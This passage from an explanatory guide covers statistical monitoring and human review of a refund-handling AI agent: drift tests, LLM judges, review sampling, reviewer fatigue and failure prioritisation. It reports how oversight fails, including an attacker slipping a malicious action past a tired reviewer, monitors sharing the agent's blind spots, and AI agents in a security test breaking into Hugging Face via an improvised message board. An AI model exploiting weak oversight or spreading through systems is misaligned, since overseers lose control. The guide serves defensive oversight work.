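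|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more in one month | 60 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 7 or more in one month | 221 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| CUSUM reaches 4 | 85 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

The CUSUM detects a doubling a little sooner than the chart with its alarm at six, and gives fewer false alarms. For a tripling, the two are about equal, because a large rise is obvious from a single month. No rule can do much better with 400 trajectories a month. With a delay of 4.2 months, the agent will have paid about 420 extra wrong refunds before anyone knows.

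### Tests that stay valid when somebody checks every day

A manager with a dashboard will check it before the end of the month. If the shop tested each day's new data at the 5% level, it would have at least one false alarm in 79% of 30-day months. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports a similar experiment, which repeated a test on a moving window of recent results after every new result. On data in which nothing changed, the test gave a false alarm in 75% of 60 trials on one dataset and 67% on another.

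An *anytime-valid* test limits the probability of a false alarm at every moment at which somebody might look. One way to build such a test is as a bet. The shop starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the violation rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1%. Each time the staff read a random trajectory, they double the money if it contains a violation and otherwise multiply it by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. If the rate is still 0.5%, the average multiplier is

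0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × (0.99/0.995) = 1

so the bet makes no profit on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the probability that the money ever reaches 20 dollars to 1 in 20. The staff can check the balance after every case and stop when they like, and the probability of a false alarm stays below 5%. If the rate has doubled, the balance roughly doubles each month, and it reaches 20 dollars after a little over four months.

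*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that with a fixed budget of human labels, labelling can end before the evidence is conclusive or continue after the answer is clear. A betting test is a good way to judge an update because the shop can stop early if the new version is obviously worse and keep labelling if the result is close.

The bet works less well for open-ended monitoring because each normal month cuts the balance nearly in half. After a year without change, less than a tenth of a cent would be left, and a real rise would take many months to show. The CUSUM avoids this by starting a new bet whenever the balance falls below a dollar. Its score S is the base-2 logarithm of the balance, so an alarm at S = 4 is an alarm at 16 dollars. Zhou and colleagues explain that such a limit guarantees an average of at least 16 periods before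 a false alarm. The shop's true average is 85 months, well above that minimum.

Restarting the bet changes what the test guarantees. A single bet has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, but a CUSUM, which restarts the bet, is certain to give one if it runs for long enough.

Li compared a betting test with a close relative of the CUSUM whose limit was set from trial runs. The data were scores from a language-model judge, and the change to detect was a switch to a slightly more lenient model. The betting test gave false alarms in 3% of trials and detected the switch in 97% on one dataset and 83% on the other. The other test had a similar false-alarm rate (8% and 3%) but detected the switch in only 8% and 40% of trials. The CUSUM for the refund agent does better because the shop designed it for a specific size of change.

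Often nobody knows beforehand what will change, so Zhou and colleagues use a bet that adapts. Before each new case arrives, a program uses the earlier cases to guess how the data have shifted, then bets on that guess. The program may learn from numerical representations of the text, or a language model may describe the possible shift in words. The bet's average return on a set of older cases shows what it would earn if the data had not shifted. In tests on three sets of real text and images, including notes from a clinical AI scribe, adaptive monitors found shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm rate.

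Zhou and colleagues needed as few as 30 older cases to control false alarms. That would be too few for the shop's wrong refunds, because 30 normal cases would contain none 86% of the time. The approach is more promising for common features of a trajectory, such as a skipped date check.

### Flags from the judge

The shop's judge reads all 20,000 cases a month, so its totals vary proportionally far less than counts from 400 cases. In a normal month, it flags 279 runs, with a standard deviation of about 17. If wrong refunds double to 200, it will catch 160 of them and wrongly flag 198 good runs, for a total of 358 flags, nearly five standard deviations above normal. A control chart with its limit three standard deviations above normal would signal the change in the first month more than nine times out of ten.

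The judge would also flag about 358 runs if the agent stayed the same but the judge's specificity fell from 99% to 98.6%, so the chart can't show whether the agent or the judge changed.

Reading a random sample of the flagged runs quickly shows whether the agent or the judge has got worse. Out of 100 runs, about 45 will be real violations if the agent has got worse, and about 22 if the judge has.

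The monthly check of the judge on a fixed set of labelled cases is another safeguard. Li builds such a check into the monitor by having the judge rescore labelled items between live cases. If the scores on live cases and on labelled items both set off an alarm within a certain interval, the monitor attributes the change to the judge. Li tested this by giving the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores for good work. With 200 labelled items, one rescored after every five live cases, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 trials on one dataset and in all 120 on the other.

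The monitor did badly with a smaller set of 50 labelled items, one of which was rescored after every twenty cases. The alarm on live cases usually came long before the alarm on the fixed items, and the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 trials in which only the judge had changed. An operator who checks the judge too rarely may therefore roll back a healthy agent. The agent may also have got worse when the monitor reports a change in the judge. This was true in half of the 120 trials with the stricter prompt, because the monitor is designed to report only the judge when both have changed.

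### False alarms across many metrics

Most dashboards have several charts, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the shop tracks wrong refunds separately for 20 types of case, samples 400 cases of each type a month, and raises an alarm when any sample contains six or more wrong refunds. If the normal rate is 0.5% for every type and nothing has changed, there will be at least one alarm in 28% of months. Staff will investigate a false alarm three or four times a year, and will probably start ignoring alarms. They would also have to read 8,000 trajectories a month, twenty times their capacity.

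The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of charts. Raising each limit from six to eight lowers the combined false-alarm rate to about 2%, but each chart then detects a doubling in only 5% of months instead of 21%.

Pooling everything into one chart avoids multiple tests but can hide a problem that affects only one kind of case. Li tested this with a drop in quality on one topic and one scoring criterion. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected the drop, even when an expensive judge scored 30% of the cases. Separate monitors for each topic and criterion, with a Bonferroni correction, detected it with the same amount of scoring.

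The shop can limit both problems by choosing in advance a few measures that can trigger an alarm. It can still plot the others and use them to look for the cause after an alarm. If one of these other measures looks alarming, the shop should test that suspicion on new data, not on the data that prompted it.

### The Agent Stability Index

Another way to deal with many metrics is to combine them. Rath's Agent Stability Index averages twelve measures of how closely an agent's recent behaviour matches its early behaviour. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability.

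| Group | Measures | Weight of group | Weight of each measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | Meaning of outputs; path of reasoning; calibration of confidence | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| Tool use | Choice of tools; order of calls; values passed to tools | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Coordination between agents | Agreement; messages per handover; keeping to roles | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Behavioural boundaries | Length of output; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention | 0.20 | 0.067 |

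Rath calculates the index over a moving window of 50 interactions and counts an agent as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. If the window moves by one interaction at a time, three consecutive windows share 48 of their 50 interactions, so requiring three in a row adds little protection against chance.

All the evidence for the index comes from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, which also supplied the labels for which outputs were correct. Nobody has shown that a low score is associated with harm in a real agent. The paper doesn't derive the weights from data, and it uses three different thresholds: 0.85 for detectable drift, 0.75 for the alarm and 0.70 for a system that has drifted.

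For an operator who is worried about harm, the averaging is a more serious problem. If the agent's work becomes so bad that people have to correct every case, the measure of human intervention falls to 0, but if the other eleven measures stay at 1, the index is still 0.93. Even if all three measures of behavioural boundaries fall to 0, the index is 0.80 and there is no alarm. A harmless change can lower the index further. If the shop installs a new payment tool, and the agent then calls different tools in a different order with different values, the tool measures could all fall to 0 and the index to 0.75. A small change in wording would then set off the alarm, although no customer is worse off.

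The index would hardly register a rise in wrong refunds, the problem that matters most to the shop. If they rise from 0.5% to 1% of cases, the agent's wording, tools and sequence of calls may look the same as before in more than 99% of runs. None of the twelve measures counts rule violations, and staff can't intervene in wrong refunds they don't know about.

The individual measures can still help engineers look for a cause. A change in the order of tool calls, for example, is a useful clue. The harms the shop cares about most need their own charts, such as one each for wrong refunds, exposed customer data and unauthorised large payments. If each chart had a false-alarm rate of 1.7% a month, the three together would give a false alarm in about 5% of months.

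## Choosing which runs people should review

The refund shop's staff can read 400 runs a month. They want to find wrong refunds, so that they can recover the money and learn what went wrong, and they also want to know how many wrong refunds there are. But the runs that are best for finding wrong refunds are a poor guide to how common wrong refunds are.

If reviewers read 400 random runs, they will find about 2 of the month's 100 wrong refunds. If they instead start with the 279 runs that the judge flagged, they will find about 80 and have 121 reviews left for the 19,721 runs that the judge passed. About one in a thousand of those runs contains one of the other 20 wrong refunds, so a random sample of 121 has a nearly 90% chance of containing none of them.

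A clean sample of that size is weak evidence. By the 3/n rule for clean runs, the violation rate among passed runs could be as high as 2.5%. That would mean about 490 missed violations a month, so the total could be from 80 to about 570. Reading 400 random runs finds far fewer violations but gives a narrower range for the total, from 12 to about 360.

The much narrower range of 92 to 113 is based on the judge's sensitivity. It assumes that the judge catches the same share of violations in live runs as it did in tests with known violations. The staff can only check this by reading runs that the judge passed. In a year they would read 1,452 of these and find perhaps one violation, which would let them conclude that the judge misses fewer than about 76 a month.

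### Weighting an uneven sample

The staff can pursue both aims with *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the runs into groups and sampling each at its own rate. To estimate a total, they weight each reviewed run by the inverse of its chance of selection. If they read one run in ten from a group, each violation they find there counts as ten.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security holes in 31,132 add-ons for agents. One website supplied 64.4% of the add-ons and another 35.6%, but the researchers took half of their sample from each. They therefore gave add-ons from the larger site a weight of 0.644/0.5 = 1.29 and the others a weight of 0.356/0.5 = 0.71.

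When the shop's staff read every flagged run and 121 of the passed runs, they count each violation in a flagged run once and each violation in a passed run 163 times. In 88% of months they find no violations in the passed runs and estimate a total of 80 violations. In 11% they find one and estimate 243. The estimates average 100, which is the true figure, but no single month's estimate is correct.

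A better division uses the judge's score as well as its verdict. Runs that only just escape a flag are good candidates for review. When the researchers in *Agent Skills in the Wild* examined 50 add-ons with uncertain scores, 22 had real vulnerabilities, and experts disagreed about another 9. Suppose 721 of the shop's passed runs have scores just below the limit, and they contain 15 of the 20 missed violations:

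| Group | Runs | Wrong refunds | Reviewed | Weight | Found in an average month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 279 | 80 | 279 | 1 | 80 |
| Passed, score just below the limit | 721 | 15 | 72 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Passed, low score | 19,000 | 5 | 49 | 388 | 0.01 |

If the staff find two violations in the middle group, their estimate is 80 + 2 × 10 = 100. The estimate is least reliable for the low-score group, where the staff would find a violation about once in six and a half years, and that month's estimate would jump by 388. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in tests on language models. When samples rarely included failures, weighted estimates were either far too low or far too high because one failure accounted for the whole estimate.

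Pinterest uses a smoother version of this method to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain, the chance of selecting an item is proportional to

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views, s is a model's risk score, ν and γ control how strongly each of them counts, and ε is a small constant. The risk score only affects which items Pinterest checks and never counts as a verdict. With ν and γ both set to 1, the samples contained between 6 and 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. The shop could put dollars in place of views, which would suit an estimate of money lost.

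Leaning too hard on the risk score backfires. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but at 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because the weights had become extremely uneven. They recommend the smallest γ that produces enough violations. (Pinterest has a language model label at least 10,000 items a day for each policy, so the shop can't expect similar precision from 400 reviews.)

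Uneven weights also make the sample less useful for other questions. A standard measure of effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 124 for 279 runs with a weight of 1 and 121 with a weight of 163. If the shop wanted to know how often its agent is rude, and rudeness was unrelated to the judge's flags, its 400 reviews would give an estimate about as precise as 124 random ones would.

### Keeping a random share

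The constant ε gives every run some chance of selection, however safe it looks. A run with no chance of selection would have a weight of 1/0, and no calculation could correct for its absence. A judge may give low scores to all runs involving gift-card fraud if that kind of fraud is new to it. Staff who read only high-scoring runs would then never find the fraud, and the judge's record would still look excellent.

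Retraining can make this worse. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another Pinterest system, in which a model screens posts for low quality. People review everything the model escalates but audit only a sample of what it passes. A new model trained on those labels without correction would learn mostly from cases the old model had flagged, which could amplify the old model's blind spots. Pinterest therefore records whether each label came from an escalation or an audit and, for audits, the probability that the item was sampled. It can then use those probabilities to weight the labels, and estimate the miss rate as the weighted number of violations among passed items divided by the weighted number among all items.

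Training batches that favour recent and uncertain cases may work better than purely random ones. Gao and colleagues retrained the screening model each month on past data. When the model passed the lowest-scoring half of the items, it missed 17.7% of the low-quality items with representative random training batches, and 13.3% with batches that also favoured recent and uncertain cases. The shop could likewise use its targeted reviews to improve the judge, as long as it keeps random reviews to measure the result.

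### Which runs to read first

Staff who want to prevent harm need to decide which runs to read first. They could start with the runs most likely to contain a violation, the runs where a violation would do the most harm, or the runs least like any they have seen. But ranking by probability fills the day with refunds for 40-dollar kettles, ranking by severity fills it with large refunds that are nearly all correct, and ranking by novelty favours anything unusual, even if it is harmless.

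It makes more sense to rank runs by the harm a review would avert per minute. If p is the probability of a violation, L the loss it would cause, a the share of that loss a review could still prevent or recover, and t the review time in minutes, the value of the review is p × L × a / t. Suppose four payments have gone out and the shop can usually recover half of a wrong one:

| Run | Probability | Loss | Minutes | Dollars averted per minute |
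|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle apparently refunded on day 45 | 60% | $40 | 10 | 1.20 |
| Large order, nothing suspicious | 1% | $4,000 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Unfamiliar sequence of tool calls | 5% | $200 | 60 | 0.08 |
| Order possibly refunded twice | 20% | $600 | 15 | 4.00 |

People should review the possible double refund first, although it is neither the most likely problem nor the most severe. The formula undervalues the unfamiliar run, because reading it could reveal a fault that affects many other cases. If the review has a 5% chance of a discovery that would save the shop 500 dollars a month for six months, it is worth another 150 dollars, or 2.50 a minute, which moves the run to second place. These numbers are rough guesses, and a small error in a tiny probability matters a great deal when the loss is large, which is another reason to have a program check every large payment.

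*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested a similar idea for choosing which test scenarios to run. With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the failures, weighted by impact, that a tester with perfect knowledge could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. The advantage shrank as the number of trials approached the number of scenarios. The shop can read only 2% of its runs, so ranking should help it considerably, though results from tests may not hold for reviews of live runs.

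### Approval before an action, audit after it

A person can review a refund before the agent pays it (*approval*) or afterwards (*audit*). Approval can prevent the whole loss, so *a* is close to 1 in the formula above, but the customer has to wait. In an audit, the money has already gone, but nobody is held up and the reviewer can see what happened next, such as whether the kettle came back.

If all 279 flagged refunds wait for approval, staff can stop 80 wrong payments, but 199 correct refunds are also delayed. If staff recognise all 80 wrong payments, at 40 dollars each, the shop saves 3,200 dollars. Leaving aside staff time, approval is then worthwhile if delaying a correct refund costs the shop less than about 16 dollars in lost goodwill.

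The length of the delay depends on how close the staff are to their limit. If λ cases arrive per month and people can clear μ, queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision as

W = 1/(μ − λ)

when cases arrive at random and review times vary widely. With 279 approvals and a capacity of 400, W is 1/121 of a month, or about 1.4 working hours, provided that staff put audits aside whenever an approval is waiting. If the judge's specificity slips and flags rise to 379, W becomes 1/21 of a month, which is a full working day. Only 21 reviews are then left for audits. At 450 flags a month there is no stable average, because the backlog grows by 50 cases every month. After six months, a new case would wait about 16 working days.

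Before that happens, the shop has to decide what to do with overdue cases. It could release small refunds after a day and put them in the audit pool, but hold large ones until someone reviews them. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft similarly holds that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Deciding what counts as risky takes judgement. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Of 125 actions by a coding agent, the cautious reviewer called 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87.

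A backlog is visible, but reviewers under pressure may instead read faster, which keeps the queue short while the checks become worthless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any failure reveals it. The shop should therefore track minutes per review as well as queue length.

### How accurate reviewers are

The calculations so far assume that a person who reads a violation recognises it, but recent studies give little support for that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that kept asking for permission to run commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

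The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its automated alternative. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command, but this alone is weak evidence that they are careless too, because most of those commands are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, which suggests that they do look closely when a decision seems worth their time.

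Fatigue is part of the problem. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to 20%. When this reviewer checked all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumptions. Real reviewers may also start from a much lower level, as Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

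An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one bad request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard sent most routine actions for approval, the reviewer approved a malicious action 40% of the time after the attacker had sent 50 harmless ones. With a more selective guard, the reviewer stayed reliable until the attacker had sent about 100.

People review better when they have more time and a reason to look, but they still don't do it well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is no evidence of a careful review. They spent 10.8 minutes per task when they succeeded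 and 5.8 when they failed, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

A recent failure seemed to make participants more alert, but not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and come from different tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The shop's staff may be similarly alert when they read flagged runs, since the flag is a warning. Runs picked for random audits carry no such warning, and almost all of them will be clean. If staff recognise only half of the violations in passed runs, a clean sample of 121 allows for about 980 missed violations a month instead of 490.

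The way a system presents a run also affects how people review it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people check an agent that uses a web browser. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Each of the paper's three studies had only 12 participants.

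Some approval requests don't give people enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. At the shop, "Approve refund 5512?" would be as uninformative. A useful request would give the amount, the delivery date from the carrier and the thirty-day limit, taken from the shop's records instead of the agent's description.

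Experienced staff can also misjudge a good alert. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff on call traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test didn't need to stop.

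Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent avoided manipulative web designs more often in 14 of 16 tasks. They often did so by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, but this increased their workload and narrowed their attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, tracking how their approval rates change as they tire, and excluding anyone who benefits from an approval.

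### Models as first reviewers

Models are attractive first reviewers because they can read every run and don't get bored. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%, and its performance didn't fall as sessions grew longer. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a monitor at OpenAI read tens of millions of trajectories from the company's internal coding agents in five months and sent people about 1,000 moderate alerts. It also flagged every case that employees had reported. That is encouraging, but the comparison can't reveal problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

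The main objection is that a model may miss the same errors the agent makes. If the refund agent misreads 3 May as 5 March, a judge built on a similar model may misread it too and pass the refund. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

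Adding more models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, but a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made errors independently, a majority vote would be right over 99% of the time. But when several of the tested models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

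Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that both made mistakes on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other helped little. Some of these shared errors may be due to disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers.

Human reviewers also tend to miss what models miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

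There is still a strong case for letting models review first, because otherwise the shop would leave 98% of runs unread. The runs that the judge passes need a check that doesn't rely on interpreting the same text the same way. For example, a program that compares the payment with the delivery date in the carrier's database will catch a misread date whether or not a model would. For violations that take judgement to identify, random human audits are the best check available, but the shop has to measure how good its auditors are.

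### Dividing the 400 reviews

In a normal month, the staff could approve or refuse the 279 flagged refunds in order of expected harm, audit 101 randomly chosen passed runs, and review 20 planted cases whose answers the shop already knows. The planted cases should look like live ones, and some should contain wrong refunds that the judge missed. If half of the planted cases contain violations, reviewers will see 120 planted violations in a year, enough to estimate their sensitivity to within about nine percentage points.

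Telling reviewers which planted cases they missed may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

If flags rise to 379, the shop could read only 279 of the flagged runs and keep its audits and planted cases. These are easy to drop because no customers are waiting for them, but without them the shop couldn't tell whether the judge or its own reviewers had got worse. If 39 of the 379 flagged runs involve large payments, the staff would read all 39 and a random 240 of the other 340, counting each violation among the 240 as 340/240, or about 1.42. The remaining 100 small refunds would go out without review, but the shop could still estimate how many were wrong.

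## Choosing which failures to fix first

After a few months of reviews, the refund shop has a list of violations. The agent has paid refunds it should have refused, emailed one customer's details to another and opened the same support ticket twice. Most of these violations have one of a few causes, so the engineers sort the violations into *failure modes*, groups that share a cause and could share a fix. They then choose which group to work on.

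### Sorting violations into failure modes

For each violation, a reviewer notes the first wrong step in the trajectory, its likely cause, and a change that would have prevented it. Violations belong in the same group if one change would prevent them all. It helps to have two people sort the first fifty separately, because they will tend to disagree about groups that aren't clearly defined.

Software security has a similar practice. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends that an organisation rank each pairing of a fix with an installed product that needs it. Such a ranking is easier to act on than a list of complaints.

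The size of each group should come from the weighted counts in the review sample. The judge detects late refunds more easily than refunds of the wrong amount, so an unweighted count of the violations people have read would overstate how common late refunds are.

### Three failure modes, three orders

Suppose the shop ends up with three failure modes and an engineer estimates what it would take to repair each one:

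| Failure mode | Cases a month | Loss per case | Loss a month | Days of work | Reduction | Loss averted a month | Loss averted per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 100 | $40 | $4,000 | 10 | 70% | $2,800 | $280 |
| Customer data sent to the wrong person | 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 5 | 50% | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Duplicate tickets | 1,000 | $1 | $1,000 | 1 | 90% | $900 | $900 |

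Duplicate tickets are the most frequent failure, followed by wrong refunds and then data leaks. Ranking the failures by expected loss reverses that order. Ranking them by loss averted per day of work also puts data leaks first, but moves duplicate tickets ahead of wrong refunds.

The last order is best if the shop plans to make all three repairs, because each repair delays the savings from the next. With 20 working days in a month, the leak repair will save 250 dollars a day once finished, and the ticket repair 45. Repairing the leaks first delays the ticket repair by five days, which costs 225 dollars, while repairing the tickets first delays the leak repair by one day, which costs 250. The difference is only 25 dollars, so the order of these two hardly matters. Repairing the refunds before the leaks would be much worse, because it would delay the leak repair by ten days and cost 2,500 dollars.

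The ranking depends on how the engineers group the failures. Wrong refunds come last as a single group, but 30 of the 100 in the January figures went to claims made after the thirty-day limit. Suppose the engineers could stop 28 of those 30 by spending one of the ten days on a date check in the payment tool. That day would avert 1,120 dollars of losses a month, more than a day spent on anything else in the table, so the date check would come first. The other nine days would avert 1,680 dollars a month, or about 187 for each day of work.

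Merging groups can matter as much. A scaffold that repeats a call after a timeout might open a second ticket in one case and pay a second refund in another. If the fault that causes the duplicate tickets also caused ten of the month's wrong refunds, the one-day repair would prevent another 360 dollars in losses, for a total of 1,260, and would rank above fixing the data leaks.

Ranking failures by count is the easiest method to distort. If the duplicate tickets are split into twenty kinds of 50 each, wrong refunds move to the top of the list even though the agent hasn't changed.

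### What two leaks can support

The shop counts leaks with a program that compares the recipient of every email with the customer on the order. It found two last month, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 7.2 a month for the underlying rate. At the low end, the leak repair averts about 120 dollars in losses per day of work and ranks last. At the high end, it averts about 3,600. It ranks first only if the rate is above 1.8 a month, which is just below the estimate of two.

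The loss per case is just as uncertain. If a leak costs less than 4,500 dollars, the ticket repair goes first. The figure of 40 dollars per wrong refund also holds only if something else already stops the large ones. If four of the 100 refunds were for 4,000 dollars, the refund repair would prevent almost 1,400 dollars in losses per day of work and move from last place to first.

Although the ranking is fragile, the shop should still repair the leaks before the refunds, because that order would cost less if it turned out to be wrong. If the shop starts with the leaks and the true rate is 0.24 a month, the mistake costs about 400 dollars. If it starts with the refunds and the true rate is 7.2 a month, the mistake costs about 8,300 dollars.

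It is better to measure more before making a repair when the result could change the decision and the measurement costs less than the mistake it might prevent. The same program could search two earlier months of stored emails in half a day. If it found four more leaks, the total would be six in three months, with an interval from 0.7 to 4.4 a month. Even at the low end, the leak repair would save about 370 dollars per day of work and still rank above the refunds. Waiting two months for new leaks would provide as much evidence, but the shop would forgo about 10,000 dollars of savings.

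Measurement is more valuable before an expensive repair. Suppose the shop is considering a rebuild of its customer records that takes 60 days, costs 30,000 dollars and removes 90% of leaks. Over a year, the rebuild pays for itself only if there are more than 0.56 leaks a month. If the interval for the leak rate runs from 0.2 to 7.2 a month, the shop can't tell whether the rebuild would pay for itself. Half a day of searching could settle this, for example by narrowing the interval to between 0.7 and 4.4, which is entirely above 0.56.

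### Scoring schemes from engineering and security

Other fields have ranked failures for decades. Most of their schemes rely on ratings, because engineers often have no reliable figures for how often a failure occurs or how much loss it causes, and so can't multiply the two. Four of the six schemes below come from software security, where a *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use.

| Scheme | Inputs | Rule |
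|---|---|---|
| Risk priority number, from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, each rated from 1 to 10 | Multiply the three ratings |
| Risk matrix | A class of frequency and a class of severity | Look up the cell where they meet |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | How an attacker can exploit the flaw, and the damage to a system's data and operation | A formula gives a score from 0 to 10 |
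| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | The flaw's description and age, available attack code, observed attacks | A statistical model gives the probability of an attack within 30 days |
| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | State of exploitation, exposure, ease of automation, human impact | A decision tree gives one of four levels of urgency |
| OWASP's AIVSS, for AI agents | A CVSS score, ten traits of the agent, maturity of attacks, strength of safeguards | A formula gives a score from 0 to 10 |

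In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, rate each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ratings. The shop's engineers might rate wrong refunds 5, 6 and 6, for a score of 180, and data leaks 9, 3 and 6, for a score of 162. If a colleague rates the frequency of leaks as 4, leaks score 216 and rank above refunds. Nobody can say which rating is right, because the plausible rates for leaks differ by a factor of thirty. The ratings also aren't proportional to the quantities they represent. If a duplicate ticket has a severity of 2, a leak's severity rating is 4.5 times as high, but its cost is 5,000 times as high.

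Risk matrices have a related problem. Suppose the shop calls fewer than 10 cases a month rare and more than 500 frequent, and calls losses under 10 dollars mild and over 1,000 dollars severe. Leaks are rare and severe, refunds are in the middle on both scales, and duplicate tickets are frequent and mild. A typical matrix would rate all three as medium risks, although leaks cost 10,000 dollars a month, refunds 4,000 and duplicate tickets 1,000. A matrix can also rank a less costly failure above a more costly one. Nine cases a month at 9,000 dollars each (81,000 dollars in total) would be medium, while 600 cases at 11 dollars each (6,600 dollars) would be high.

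The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described these faults in 2008. He showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases under 10%. When frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as they are at the shop, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Random variation would also move a failure mode that averages 10 cases a month back and forth across the "rare" boundary, without any change in the agent.

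CVSS is the standard measure of severity in software security. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, give the formula for version 3. For a flaw that affects only the part of the system containing it, the score is the sum of two terms, with a maximum of 10:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The first four letters stand for fixed weights that depend on where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to take part. C, I and A represent damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. If anyone on the internet can easily read all of a system's data but can't alter it, the terms are 3.9 and 3.6, and the score is 7.5.

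The main fault of CVSS for agents is that its formula leaves out how often a failure occurs. An agent that gives away customer data on every request could get the same score as one that does so once in 10,000 requests. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the organisation that publishes CVSS, warns that the base score measures severity and not risk. The CVSS SIG, which maintains the system, recommends in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that users add information about current threats and their own systems, because base scores describe the worst case. Hellsten and colleagues also cite a survey of 196 professional users in which ratings differed between people, and for the same person over time.

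EPSS does estimate a probability. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines two measures of EPSS's performance: *efficiency*, the share of prioritised vulnerabilities that attackers go on to exploit, and *coverage*, the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the user had prioritised. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) tested the third version of EPSS on attacks in December 2022. With the cut-off that best balanced the two measures, efficiency was 78.5% and coverage 67.8%, compared with 6.5% and 32.3% for CVSS. In June 2026, Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a further improvement, from 0.514 to 0.633 on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. The company helps build EPSS, so these are the developers' own figures.

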